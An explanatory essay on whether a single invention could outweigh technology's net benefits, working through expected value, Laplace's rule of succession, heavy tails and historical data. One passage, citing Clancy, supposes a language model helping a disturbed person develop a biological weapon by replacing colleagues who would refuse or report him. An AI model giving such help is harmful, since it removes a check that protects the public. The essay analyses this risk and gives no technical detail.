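# Black swan technologies: could one invention outweigh all the good that technology has done?

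## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Technology, meaning tools, techniques and the knowledge behind them, accounts for most of the long rise in human living standards. Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter New Things Under the Sun, says this is the usual view among economists, and he thinks technology has so far done more good than harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), calls its cumulative effect on the human condition "overwhelmingly positive". The world's population has grown about a thousandfold over the last ten thousand years, and income per person and life expectancy have also risen in the last two centuries.

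Biology has given people vaccines. Suppose it one day also gives anyone with basic laboratory training a way to make a virus that could kill most of humanity, and someone makes and releases it. The harm could exceed all the good that medicine, and perhaps all technology, had ever done. Many people infer from the long run of beneficial inventions that the next big one will also turn out well, after some trouble at the start. How much can they learn from that record about the chance of an invention as harmful as the virus? If they can learn little, how should they act?

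### Two claims that people run together

Someone who worries about such a virus may mean that a single technology could do more harm than all earlier technology did good. Or they may mean that the chance of such a technology makes further progress a bad bet on average. The first claim, about size, can be true while the second, about expectation, is false. Many arguments about progress go wrong because people defend one claim and attack the other.

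Optimists tend to misjudge how much harm a single technology could do. In Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, the American political writer Matthew Yglesias described how they move from a true observation, that technology has on net made human life enormously better, to the conclusion that each new technology is good. Cigarettes, crack cocaine and the recent gains in the efficiency of making fentanyl are counterexamples, though the fentanyl gains came out of the same broad field of chemistry as many useful drugs. These cases show that some technologies are bad, but they are much weaker evidence that one invention could outweigh all the good technology has done, since none of them came close to cancelling the gains from medicine. To do that, a technology would have to harm nearly everyone, or do harm that nobody could later repair.

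Pessimists are more likely to make mistakes about expectation, by going straight from "this could be a disaster" to "we should stop". Stopping would do harm too. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe think that ending all technological development would be harmful enough to be a catastrophe itself. So the claim about expectation needs some arithmetic.

### Expected value and the break-even probability

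The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives saved, which is better than the certainty of saving one (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*).

Suppose humanity has made 1,000 inventions, each with a net benefit (total good minus total harm) of 1 unit, for a total gain of 1,000 units. One possible future invention would do 10,000 units of net harm, ten times everything gained so far, so the claim about size is true in this imaginary world. But if the chance of that invention is 1 in 10,000, its expected harm is 10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 unit. This equals the net benefit of one ordinary invention, so a society that gave up one ordinary invention to eliminate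 the danger would expect to break even.

The break-even probability is the chance of a bad outcome at which an invention's expected harm equals its expected benefit. Suppose an invention brings a benefit *b* if it goes well and a loss *L* if it goes badly, and *p* is the chance that it goes badly. Its expected value is (1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *L*, which is zero when *p* = *b* / (*b* + *L*). With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 10,000, the break-even probability is about 1 in 10,000, and the invention is a good bet only if *p* is lower than that.

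The formula leaves out the 1,000 units of past gain because people cannot now lose what earlier generations have already enjoyed. Those units matter only for the claim about size. Whether to go on depends on what the next invention would bring and what harm it might do. So a loss smaller than the whole past gain can also make progress a bad bet. For example, an invention that would bring 1 unit of gain but might cause a loss of 500 is not worth having once the chance of disaster passes about 1 in 500.

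Nearly all the difficulty then lies in estimating *p*. If *p* rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss rises from 1 unit to 10. Small chances also add up. If each of the next 1,000 inventions carries an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5 percent, yet someone who goes by expected value alone would be indifferent about whether to develop each one.

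Most people do not reason this way. Coleman's group asked 185 Americans how likely human extinction is this century, and the median answer was 5 percent. The group also asked them how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, and the median answer was 30 percent. In another of the group's experiments, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value did not change how participants ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other ordinary concerns. The participants may have been making a mistake, or expected value may leave out something they care about. Coleman and colleagues use expected value as a benchmark, but acknowledge that philosophers have proposed other rules for extinction.

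### What makes an event a black swan

Before Europeans reached Australia, they assumed that all swans were white, and one black swan was enough to prove them wrong. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Nassim Taleb named events with three attributes after the bird. A Black Swan lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it has happened, people make up explanations that make it look predictable.

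Taleb adds that whether an event is a Black Swan depends on what a person knows. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the men who planned them. A Black Swan can also be good. Taleb thinks almost every important technology was an unplanned Black Swan, so he advises people to seek exposure to lucky surprises while making themselves robust against ruinous ones. If he is right, the unpredictability that makes invention dangerous has also produced much of the good that technology has done, and it would be hard to remove the danger without losing the good.

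The two technologies that come up most often in this debate fit Taleb's definition of a black swan only loosely, because people have already foreseen the harm they could do. Experts whom Coleman and colleagues cite name engineered pandemics and uncontrolled artificial intelligence among the most likely causes of human extinction this century, along with nuclear war and runaway climate change. "Grey swan", a term for an event that people know to be possible but think unlikely, is arguably the better label. The two technologies still fit the part of Taleb's definition about the past, since the record contains no engineered pandemic or AI system that killed most of humanity. In this looser sense, a black swan technology is one whose effect is rare in kind, extreme in size, not predictable from the earlier record and harmful enough to outweigh the past net benefit of technology, though people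 may well have described it beforehand.

Foresight is still useful, because people can prepare for a danger they have described if they take the description seriously. Taleb points out that if the September 11 attacks had seemed reasonably conceivable the day before, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would not have happened.

### Whose gains and losses count

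Whether technology does more harm than good depends on who is counted. Ocean-going ships enriched much of the world, but Yglesias (2026), in *Technological progress isn't always good*, observes that they were only bad for the Inca, even in the long run, because the newcomers destroyed Inca society. Bostrom restricts his positive verdict on technology to humans, and says in a note that the net effect on other animals is harder to assess because modern factory farming mistreats them in large numbers. A reader who gives those animals much weight may find the past net benefit a good deal smaller, and so easier for one invention to outweigh.

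The widest gap is between people alive now and people who may live later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates a break-even probability for people alive now. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom assumes that without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it lengthens the average remaining life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 percent.

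The break-even probability of 97 percent depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same calculation would give 33 percent. The result also depends on leaving out future generations, which Bostrom does deliberately, keeping them for later work. Suppose we include them, and that humanity would last another million years at its present size if it never built superintelligence. Extinction would then eliminate a million years of future life for each person now alive. Suppose also that superintelligence would do nothing for those later people even if it went well. The gain is still 1,360 years per living person, but the possible loss is now more than a million, so the break-even probability falls to about 0.14 percent, or roughly 1 in 740. It would be higher if superintelligence also made later lives longer or safer, but the fall from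 97 percent comes entirely from counting future generations.

Counting everyone who might ever live has its own drawback. The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes on threats to humanity's survival, objects to giving the far future less weight. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agrees, but warns that giving the future its full weight threatens to make the living "moral slaves to that future".

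### Why extinction differs from a catastrophe

A catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Extinction is the death of all humans, or of nearly all in studies that define it that way. An invention could be ruinous without threatening extinction. Bostrom asks whether the "urn" of possible inventions contains one that would devastate civilization, which he defines as killing at least 15 percent of the world's people or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined.

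The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) repeats the comparison. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more. Judged by deaths alone, the difference between peace and the first war is far greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because killing everyone also prevents future generations from existing.

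He expected most people to disagree, and they do. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allows recovery. Some philosophers agree with them. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, sets out the position that extinction, other things equal, makes the world neither better nor worse, because what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. On this view, people who never come to exist lose nothing, so the last 80 million deaths would be terrible for those who died, but the empty future after them would add no harm. Anyone who accepts this must also leave the million years out of the calculation above.

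Whether society can recover from a disaster matters even to people who give no weight to future generations. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists leaded gasoline, thalidomide and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer as bets on technology that went badly, and says that society mostly recovered from all of them. He then imagines ten technologies, each equally likely to go well or badly. If society can recover from the failures, some people die in accidents and everyone else ends up rich. If any one failure would kill everybody, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. In the units used earlier, a world that survives a loss of 10,000 can make up for it with 10,000 more ordinary inventions, but after extinction there is nobody left to make them.

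Ord explains how this affects the claim about expectation in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Imagine that humanity has ten years left and that the quality of life rises by one each year, from 1 to 10, for a total of 55. A burst of progress now moves everything a year ahead, so that the first year is worth 2. If an outside cause such as an asteroid fixes the date of the end, the ten years run from 2 to 11 and the total rises to 65. But if the end comes from an invention that progress itself brings nearer, it also arrives a year early, leaving nine years that run from 2 to 10 and total 54.

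Ord takes no position on which kind of end is more likely. His argument is about speeding up all progress, so it leaves open whether progress is better than stagnation. But it does show that historians could prove that progress has improved people's lives and might still not know whether faster progress is good. Economists avoid this problem in many models by assuming that the future never ends.

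Nobody knows when a disaster might happen, so researchers often express the danger as a hazard rate, the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened already. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which future benefits and harms count for less. At 3 percent, the medium rate in Bostrom's paper on superintelligence, a benefit a century away counts about a twentieth as much as the same benefit today. If a million-year future brought the same benefit every year, its first hundred years would make up roughly 95 percent of its discounted value.

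## The historical record and the case for expecting more of the same

The case for optimism about technology rests on how much human life has improved since about 1800. In *The Golden Age of Humanity?* (2025), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and Marian Tupy, who edits the website HumanProgress.org, give figures for Europe and the world. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), the economists Jones and Summers report similar gains in the United States. Big Think's *The Well-Lived Life*, a book chapter by the writer Jason Crawford, gives figures for income growth in Canada.

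| Measure | Earlier | Recent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, Europe | 33 years (1800) | 79 years | Pinker and Tupy |
| Children dying before age five, Europe | a third to a half (before 1900) | 0.3 percent | Pinker and Tupy |
| People in extreme poverty, world | 90 percent (about 1800) | under 9 percent | Pinker and Tupy |
| Life expectancy, United States | 47.3 years (1900) | 78.5 years (2018) | Jones and Summers |
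| Infant deaths per 1,000 births, United States | 100 (1915) | 5.6 (2017) | Jones and Summers |
| Income per person, Canada, after inflation | $1,441 (1820) | $45,530 (2022) | Big Think |

In 1900, 18 percent of American boys died before their first birthday. By 2005, an American male's cumulative risk of death did not reach 18 percent until age 62. No plausible correction to the data would reverse changes of this size, although Pinker and Tupy are advocates and historians can argue about how to measure poverty in 1800.

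Public health programs also produced several of the largest gains in life expectancy, such as by providing clean water in the early twentieth century and later by campaigning against smoking. As Jones and Summers point out, these programs depended on research too. Governments cleaned the water because of the germ theory of disease, and discouraged smoking because researchers had shown that it kills.

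### Extending the record into the future

Pinker and Tupy mostly make a claim about the present. Arguing against people who admire the Middle Ages, they call the 21st century, with all its troubles, "a better time to live than any time before". Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, also makes a forecast. Crawford's *How innovation reshaped human life in just a few generations* calls the progress of the last few centuries "about the greatest thing ever to happen to humanity". In *Problem-solving is fundamental to human nature*, Crawford argues that this progress can continue because people are good at solving problems, and cites "our track record" as the proof.

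He starts from the failure of earlier pessimists, who would pick a trend, such as the growth of oil production, and point out that it could not go on forever. They were right about each trend, since every oil field runs down and every type of engine reaches its limits. But people found new fields, and went from the water wheel to the steam engine, the internal combustion engine and the gas turbine. Someone who had blindly assumed that a solution would turn up would have predicted better than the pessimists.

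Crawford does not think this was luck, and gives two reasons to expect it to continue. First, people still have an enormous number of things to try. Chemists estimate that there are more than 10⁶⁰ possible small drug molecules, while the main databases of known chemicals list around 10⁸. Second, scientific understanding can guide the search. Winemakers, for example, used to rely on a slow and unreliable bacterium to remove a sour acid from wine. Once biologists understood which enzyme removed the acid, they moved its gene into yeast, making an organism that evolution would never have produced.

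This is a good argument against people who think progress will run out, but a much weaker one against people who worry about what we will discover. The untried molecules and genomes include poisons and viruses as well as medicines, and the understanding that helps biologists find a cure can also help them find a weapon. Crawford would treat such a weapon as one more problem to solve, and he warns against complacency as well as defeatism. But he also says that people usually discover problems before they discover the solutions. That does little lasting damage when there is time to work on a problem, but if the problem is a virus that kills nearly everyone within months, the solution may come too late.

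### How much research has paid back

Jones and Summers estimate the gains by imagining that the United States stops all innovation for one year and then resumes with the same projects. The country saves a year's spending on research and development, about 2.7 percent of its income. But it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so its income is 1.8 percent lower in each future year than it would have been. With a discount rate of 5 percent, that permanent loss is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36 percent of one year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives 13.3, so each dollar of research brings about $13.30 in benefits. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, round this to $14.

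The general formula for the return is (*g* / *r*) / (*x* / *y*), where *g* is the growth rate, *r* the discount rate, and *x* / *y* the share of income that goes to research. The return is $66.70 per dollar if *r* is 1 percent, and $9.50 if it is 7 percent. It also falls to $4.90 if the benefits take 20 years to arrive, and to between $4 and $5.30 if the cost includes the new machines and buildings that put the research to use. But these figures may be too low, because official statistics probably understate growth, and income leaves out most of the value of living longer. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate, and think that corrections for health or inflation could easily raise it to $10 or even $20.

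Jones and Summers's method covers the whole economy, so it counts the cost of every failed project, whereas studies of single inventions tend to pick successes. Other economists have found high returns by different methods. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, draw on changes in the budgets of American research agencies that had little to do with the state of the economy. They estimate a gross return of 140 to 210 percent on public research outside defense, compared with the 67 percent that Jones and Summers calculate for all research. They find no measurable gain in productivity from defense research within 15 years, though productivity does not measure whether that research made the country safer. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, estimate that the return on American nondefense research is about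 twice as high when gains to other countries are included.

All these figures measure output, which leaves out some of the harm that technology does. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* gives fossil fuels as the largest example. If a factory pollutes the air for free, economists count what it produces but not the damage from its pollution, so they overestimate productivity growth. In *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022), Tom Davidson estimated the returns to research for the funder Open Philanthropy. He warns that the model leaves out possible harms such as a higher risk of global catastrophe. He also thinks that returns were plausibly much higher in the past, when fewer people did research, so the historical average may overstate the returns to the next project.

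The return also depends only on what happened. If American research had carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a worldwide disaster every year since 1950, but none had occurred, Jones and Summers would have calculated the same $13.30.

### Why invention has tended to do good

Knowing what caused technology's good record helps us judge whether to expect more of the same. In New Things Under the Sun, Matt Clancy offers three causes. The first is that invention takes work, and people rarely do that work without expecting to benefit. Inventors benefit by using their inventions or selling them, and to sell an invention, they have to make something other people want.

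The second is that harmful projects have trouble recruiting. Frontier research takes ever larger teams of specialists. A vaccine team can advertise for staff, publish its results and ask strangers for help, but a group that wants to kill people has to work in secret, and anyone it approaches might report it.

Finally, progress gives better tools to the people who try to stop misuse. Clancy's examples include wiretaps, satellites and wastewater testing for new pathogens. He expects these tools to improve faster than those of people who misuse technology, because people with good aims can work openly, and in a democracy many of these tools go to authorities who act for the public.

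These causes make the optimistic argument much stronger because they would also apply to inventions nobody has thought of yet. Clancy doesn't think they guarantee a good result. Governments have built weapons in secret with large teams, and authoritarian rulers have used technology to oppress people. The first cause also doesn't prevent harm that the inventor and the buyer fail to notice. Drivers wanted leaded gasoline because it stopped their engines from knocking, and builders found asbestos useful. Bocconi University's essay explains that such surprises are common because people often get an invention to work before they understand how it works. An inventor with good intentions could cause a very large disaster in the same way, and would have no trouble hiring specialists to help.

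Clancy worries that artificial intelligence will weaken the second cause. He imagines a clever, fairly wealthy and very disturbed person who develops a biological weapon with the help of a language model trained on the whole scientific literature. The AI, which has no bad aims of its own in this example, replaces the colleagues who would have refused to help or called the police.

Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 10 million people around the world have relevant scientific skills, and that one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, would help to commit mass murder. If the weapon takes a team of 50, half of them must find each other without alerting anyone, which is close to impossible. If one person with an AI system can do the work, there are 100 possible projects. AI would also help the authorities detect outbreaks sooner or develop vaccines faster. But if they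 stopped 99 of the projects, one would still go ahead. So whether AI makes the world more dangerous depends on how much it helps each side, and the earlier record comes from a time when attackers needed colleagues.

### Counting farmed animals

Clancy's first cause protects customers, so it does not cover animals in factory farms. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten for every person alive. Most are chickens. Modern farms could not raise so many without technology such as selective breeding, cheap fertilizer for feed crops, and refrigeration.

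Suppose technology gives each living person one unit of net benefit a year. The yearly total for people and farmed animals is then negative if the average animal suffers a net harm of more than a tenth of a unit over its life. Counting farmed fish too would lower this threshold.

People who think animals matter can still disagree about which side of the threshold we are on. A meat chicken usually lives only several weeks, and its suffering may count for far less than a tenth of what a person gains in a year from medicine, heating and enough to eat. Some animals, such as cattle on good pasture, may have lives worth living, in which case farming them adds to the total. But most farmed animals are chickens in crowded sheds, and it is hard to be confident that their lives are good. Anyone who gives their suffering substantial weight should doubt that the total has been positive in recent decades,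 when the number of farmed chickens grew fastest.

Factory farming also shows that Clancy's three causes can all operate while a very large harm develops. The inventors of factory farming served their customers, specialists joined them openly, and in most places the authorities had no law to enforce.

### People who lived through the change

Even for humans, a good long-run average can include long periods of harm. Agriculture and industrialization are arguably the two largest technological changes in history, and according to an argument that circulated in 2026, both harmed most of the people they first affected. On this view, the harm lasted roughly 10,000 years for agriculture and roughly 100 for industrialization, and the large benefits came afterwards.

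Archaeologists have long noticed that early farmers tended to be shorter than hunter-gatherers, with worse teeth and more signs of disease. In a 2022 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues estimated the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans from their bones and used DNA to predict how tall each person should have been. After accounting for these predictions, early farmers were about 3.8 centimeters shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. When the researchers also adjusted for ancestry, the difference fell to about 2.8 centimeters and was no longer statistically significant. By the Iron Age, people had regained most of the lost height.

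The harm to health was probably real, but in Europe at least, the evidence from height does not suggest that it lasted 10,000 years. Signs of disease in bones are also hard to interpret because, as James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992, a disease marks the skeleton only if the person survives it long enough. A village with many damaged skeletons may have been healthier than one where the sick died quickly.

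Whether farming did good in those thousands of years also depends on how we count people who would never have existed without it. Most of the farmers of that time were such people, because farming fed far more people than hunting and gathering could. If their lives were hard but worth living, someone who adds up all the good in the world may conclude that farming did good from early on. Someone who asks only whether it made existing people better off may conclude the opposite from the lives of the first generations of farmers.

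The evidence on industrialization is clearer. William Farr, a statistician at England's General Register Office, calculated from the deaths of 1841 that a newborn could expect to live 45 years in rural Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. In a 1998 paper, Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in Britain's large industrial cities fell in the 1830s and 1840s and did not improve much until about the 1870s.

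Defenders of industrialization reply that these miseries predated it. Cities had been deadly since Roman times, and poor families had always put their children to work. This is a fair point about any one city, but industry drew many more people into cities before they had proper sewers. Better sanitation, which also depended on science and engineering, later removed much of the harm. By this measure, the worst period lasted closer to 50 years than 100.

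Other technologies had no long period of harm. Vaccines and sanitation helped people almost immediately, and electricity and the telephone mostly did too. Two cases are too few to establish that large technological changes usually hurt people first, especially since those cases suggested the idea. But they do show that a person alive today cannot rely on the long-run average, because the gains may come too late for them, as the antibiotics of the 1940s did for a child who died in Liverpool in 1841.

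### The average and the worst case

Both of these changes turned out well for humans in the end because the harm left survivors, whose descendants solved the problems. As long as harm from technology continues to leave survivors who can do this, the historical record gives good reason to expect that technology will benefit people on average over centuries. It gives very little evidence about the chance of an invention that leaves no survivors, or too few to recover.

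Some optimists explicitly make their forecasts conditional on avoiding catastrophe. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on the history blog ACOUP, discusses Thomas Malthus, the economist who predicted that population growth would keep most people poor. Malthus was wrong partly because he assumed that the rapid population growth of an unusual period would continue. The post predicts that living standards will keep rising as long as people avoid something "remarkably foolish like a nuclear war". This forecast is reasonable, but the whole danger is that people will fail to meet its condition, and we can't infer how likely that is from two centuries of rising incomes.

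Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen have to decide how to spend money on this basis at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder (formerly Open Philanthropy) that pays for research that speeds up progress and for work on preventing catastrophes. They think the median outcome of advances in AI is likely to be positive, perhaps very positive. They still direct most of their AI funding toward preventing the worst outcomes, partly because those would be so bad and partly because companies have too little incentive to prevent them.

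## What a long run of good outcomes can and cannot prove

People have made a great many inventions, and none has yet done enough harm to outweigh all the good that technology has done. If such inventions were common, one would probably have turned up by now. So the record is some evidence that they are rare, and we can use probability theory to work out how rare.

### Laplace's rule of succession

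In the 18th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also applies to inventions. Here, an invention is disastrous if its harm outweighs all the good that earlier technology did, and harmless otherwise, even if it did a lot of damage, as leaded gasoline did. The chance that an invention is disastrous is *p*. The rule, as Zabell (1989) states it, assumes that the trials are independent, that *p* is the same in each, and that at the start every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call this last assumption a uniform prior. A prior is what someone believes before looking at the evidence.

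If each invention has a chance *p* of causing disaster, the chance of *n* harmless inventions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, we multiply the weight we gave each value of *p* by this number. If *p* were 10 percent, a run of 1,000 harmless inventions would happen less than once in 10⁴⁵ tries, so that value loses almost all its weight. If *p* were 1 in 10,000, the same run would happen about 90 percent of the time, so that value keeps most of its weight.

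The chance that the next invention is disastrous is the weighted average of *p*. The weights add up to ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p*, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The weighted sum of *p* is ∫*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p*, which is 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). Dividing this sum by the total weight gives 1/(*n* + 2). Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt prove the general version, for a coin that may be biased, in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* describes a common reading of the formula, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real count. One of these is an imaginary disaster, which keeps the estimate above zero however long the record gets.

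After 1,000 harmless inventions, then, the chance that the next one is disastrous is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1 percent. The same method gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that none of the next *m* inventions is disastrous. For the next 1,000 inventions this is 1,001/2,001, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 50 percent.

If *p* were known to be 1 in 1,002, the chance of at least one disaster in the next 1,000 inventions would be higher, about 63 percent. The rule gives a lower figure because *p* is unknown and may be much smaller than its average, and each further harmless invention makes a small *p* more likely.

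By this rule, any long record has about an even chance of lasting as long again. Counting inventions more finely doesn't change this. Someone who counts every patented improvement might find 10 million harmless inventions, and so calculate a chance of only 1 in 10 million that the next one is disastrous. But they should expect future inventions, counted the same way, to arrive just as fast, and the chance of a disaster in the next 10 million is still about even.

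An invention that would bring either a gain of 1 unit or a loss of 10,000 breaks even if the chance of disaster is about 1 in 10,000. Laplace's rule gives a chance ten times higher, so that invention is a bad bet. If the chance of disaster is 1/(*n* + 2) and the possible gain is 1 unit, the bet is good only if the possible loss is smaller than *n* + 1 units. If each past invention also brought 1 unit, technology has gained *n* units so far. So with a uniform prior, the record can justify risking a loss at most about as large as the whole past gain.

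### An upper bound, and other starting beliefs

Medical researchers often use a simpler calculation, called the rule of three, that needs no prior. If a side effect has not appeared in *n* patients, they can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*, because a side effect with that rate would be absent from all *n* patients only about 5 percent of the time. If a drug causes no severe reactions in 1,500 patients, the true rate is probably below 1 in 500.

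For 1,000 harmless inventions, the upper bound is 0.3 percent. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, we would need a record of 30,000 harmless inventions. The true chance could be anywhere below the bound, including zero.

To get an estimate we need a prior, and the choice of prior matters a great deal. The table gives the results for four priors after the same 1,000 harmless inventions.

| Belief before looking at the record | Chance that the next invention is disastrous | Chance of at least one disaster in the next 1,000 |
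|---|---|---|
| Every value of *p* is equally likely | 1 in 1,002 | 50 percent |
| Half an imaginary disaster and half an imaginary harmless invention | 1 in 2,002 | 29 percent |
| One imaginary disaster in 10,000 imaginary inventions | 1 in 11,000 | 8 percent |
| A 50 percent chance that disastrous inventions are impossible; otherwise every value of *p* is equally likely | about 1 in 1 million | 0.05 percent |

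The estimates in the last column differ by a factor of about 1,000. People with the two most different priors would disagree about whether to keep inventing, even though they agree about everything that has happened.

None of these priors is obviously right. The uniform prior implies that the first invention had a 50 percent chance of being disastrous, which is absurd for a stone axe. This is a good reason to think 1 in 1,002 is too high for an ordinary invention. The last prior is too optimistic if we have other reasons to believe that a disastrous invention is possible, and we have some from biology. Some viruses spread easily, and others kill most of the people they infect. Knowing this, we should not start with even odds that no technology could ever combine these traits in one virus.

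The third prior is closer to how a well-informed person might think. They already believe that disasters are very rare, perhaps because they understand how most inventions work. The record then moves their estimate only slightly, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11,000, and nearly all of their confidence comes from the other things they know.

### Whether future inventions resemble past ones

All these calculations assume that the next invention is no more likely to be disastrous than the first was. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, and in those terms the calculations assume that the mix of balls stays the same between draws.

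Taleb's book *The Black Swan* uses a story to show what can happen when this assumption is false. A butcher feeds a turkey for 1,000 days, and each day the turkey becomes more confident that the butcher is its friend. On day 1,001, the butcher kills it. If the turkey had used Laplace's rule that morning, it would have put its chance of being killed that day at 1 in 1,002, its lowest estimate yet.

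The story proves that a long run of good outcomes can end badly, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens, because Taleb made up the ending. The turkey's forecast was right on 1,000 of 1,001 days. The story is useful because it shows why the forecast eventually failed. The food was making the turkey worth killing, so the same process produced both the good record and the disaster.

Technology may work like this to some extent. It benefits people by giving them more power over nature, and that power can also do harm. *Extinction of the human species* points out that the last century's science and technology made possible both nuclear bombs and the tools to coordinate their use on a wide scale, and argues that further breakthroughs will probably make more devastating weapons possible. In 1800, nobody could have killed most of humanity within a few months with the inventions of the time.

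If only a few inventions have been powerful enough to cause a disaster, most of the record is irrelevant. We learn almost nothing about engineered viruses from the fact that plows didn't destroy civilization, because no plow could have. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 past inventions were powerful enough to cause a disaster, and that none did. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next such invention is disastrous is 1 in 12, and the chance of at least one disaster among the next ten is 48 percent. I would not take 1 in 12 literally, because with such a short record it comes mostly from the rule's uniform prior. But 10 good outcomes are also too few to support a figure as low as 1 in 1,000.

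The pool may also be getting safer. Governments now test drugs and inspect power plants, and better tools for detecting and treating disease could stop an outbreak that would have killed millions in 1918. Both changes are real, but we can't learn which is larger by counting past inventions. We would have to look at particular technologies and the defenses against them.

### When a few events do most of the harm

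Disasters vary in how much harm they do, though we have counted them all the same so far. If a few events cause most of the harm, statisticians call the distribution of harm heavy-tailed, and an average from the past can be badly misleading.

Human heights, by contrast, follow a bell curve, in which large deviations from the average are extremely rare. Michael Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, writes in Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015) that he would bet his house that no student taller than 7 feet 6 inches will ever walk into his classroom. If heights followed a power law, he might well meet an eight-foot student once in his career.

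The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest event does 1 unit of harm, the chance that an event does more than *x* units is 1/*x*^α, where α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 1.1, the typical (median) event does about 1.9 units of harm, but the mean is α/(α − 1), or 11 units. The worst 1 in 1,000 events each do more than about 534 units, and together they account for 0.001^(1 − 1/α), or about 53 percent, of all expected harm. With an exponent of 3, they would account for only 1 percent.

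Suppose someone has seen 100 of these events. There is a 90 percent chance that none of them was among the worst 1 in 1,000. In that case, the average harm they have seen will tend to be about 5 units, less than half of the true mean, because their sample leaves out the events that raise the mean most.

If the exponent is 1 or lower, the mean is infinite. The average of past events never stabilizes, because eventually one event is larger than all the earlier ones combined. Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" in climate economics starts from a related problem, in which expected losses are infinite.

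Benefits can be heavy-tailed too, as with Taleb's lucky surprises, so a short record may also understate the average benefit. Heavy tails don't prove that invention is a bad bet. But when harms are heavy-tailed, the average harm in a record of typical inventions is a poor guide to the expected harm if the record contains no very large harm.

### Two thousand years of war

Nobody can measure the tail exponent for disastrous inventions, because there haven't been any. War is the closest substitute with a long record. In the mid-20th century, Lewis Fry Richardson discovered that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Fagan, Knight and colleagues call this finding one of the few robust quantitative results in political science in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019).

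In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected data on 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They also included some mass killings by dictators. To compare wars across the centuries, they multiplied each death toll by the growth in world population since then. The An Lushan rebellion in 8th-century China killed perhaps 13 million people when the world had about 240 million, so it counts as roughly 390 million deaths today. World War II, with 73 million deaths, counts as about 230 million.

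Cirillo and Taleb's estimates correspond to a tail exponent of about 0.65, which means the tail is extremely heavy. With an exponent below 1, the mean appears to be infinite, but it must be finite because a war can't kill more people than there are. They therefore rescaled the death tolls with a formula that leaves the toll almost unchanged for a war that kills 1 percent of humanity, raises it by about 40 percent for one that kills half, and makes it infinite for one that kills everybody. They fitted a standard heavy-tailed curve to the rescaled data, converted the curve back to real deaths, and calculated its mean, which they call the shadow mean.

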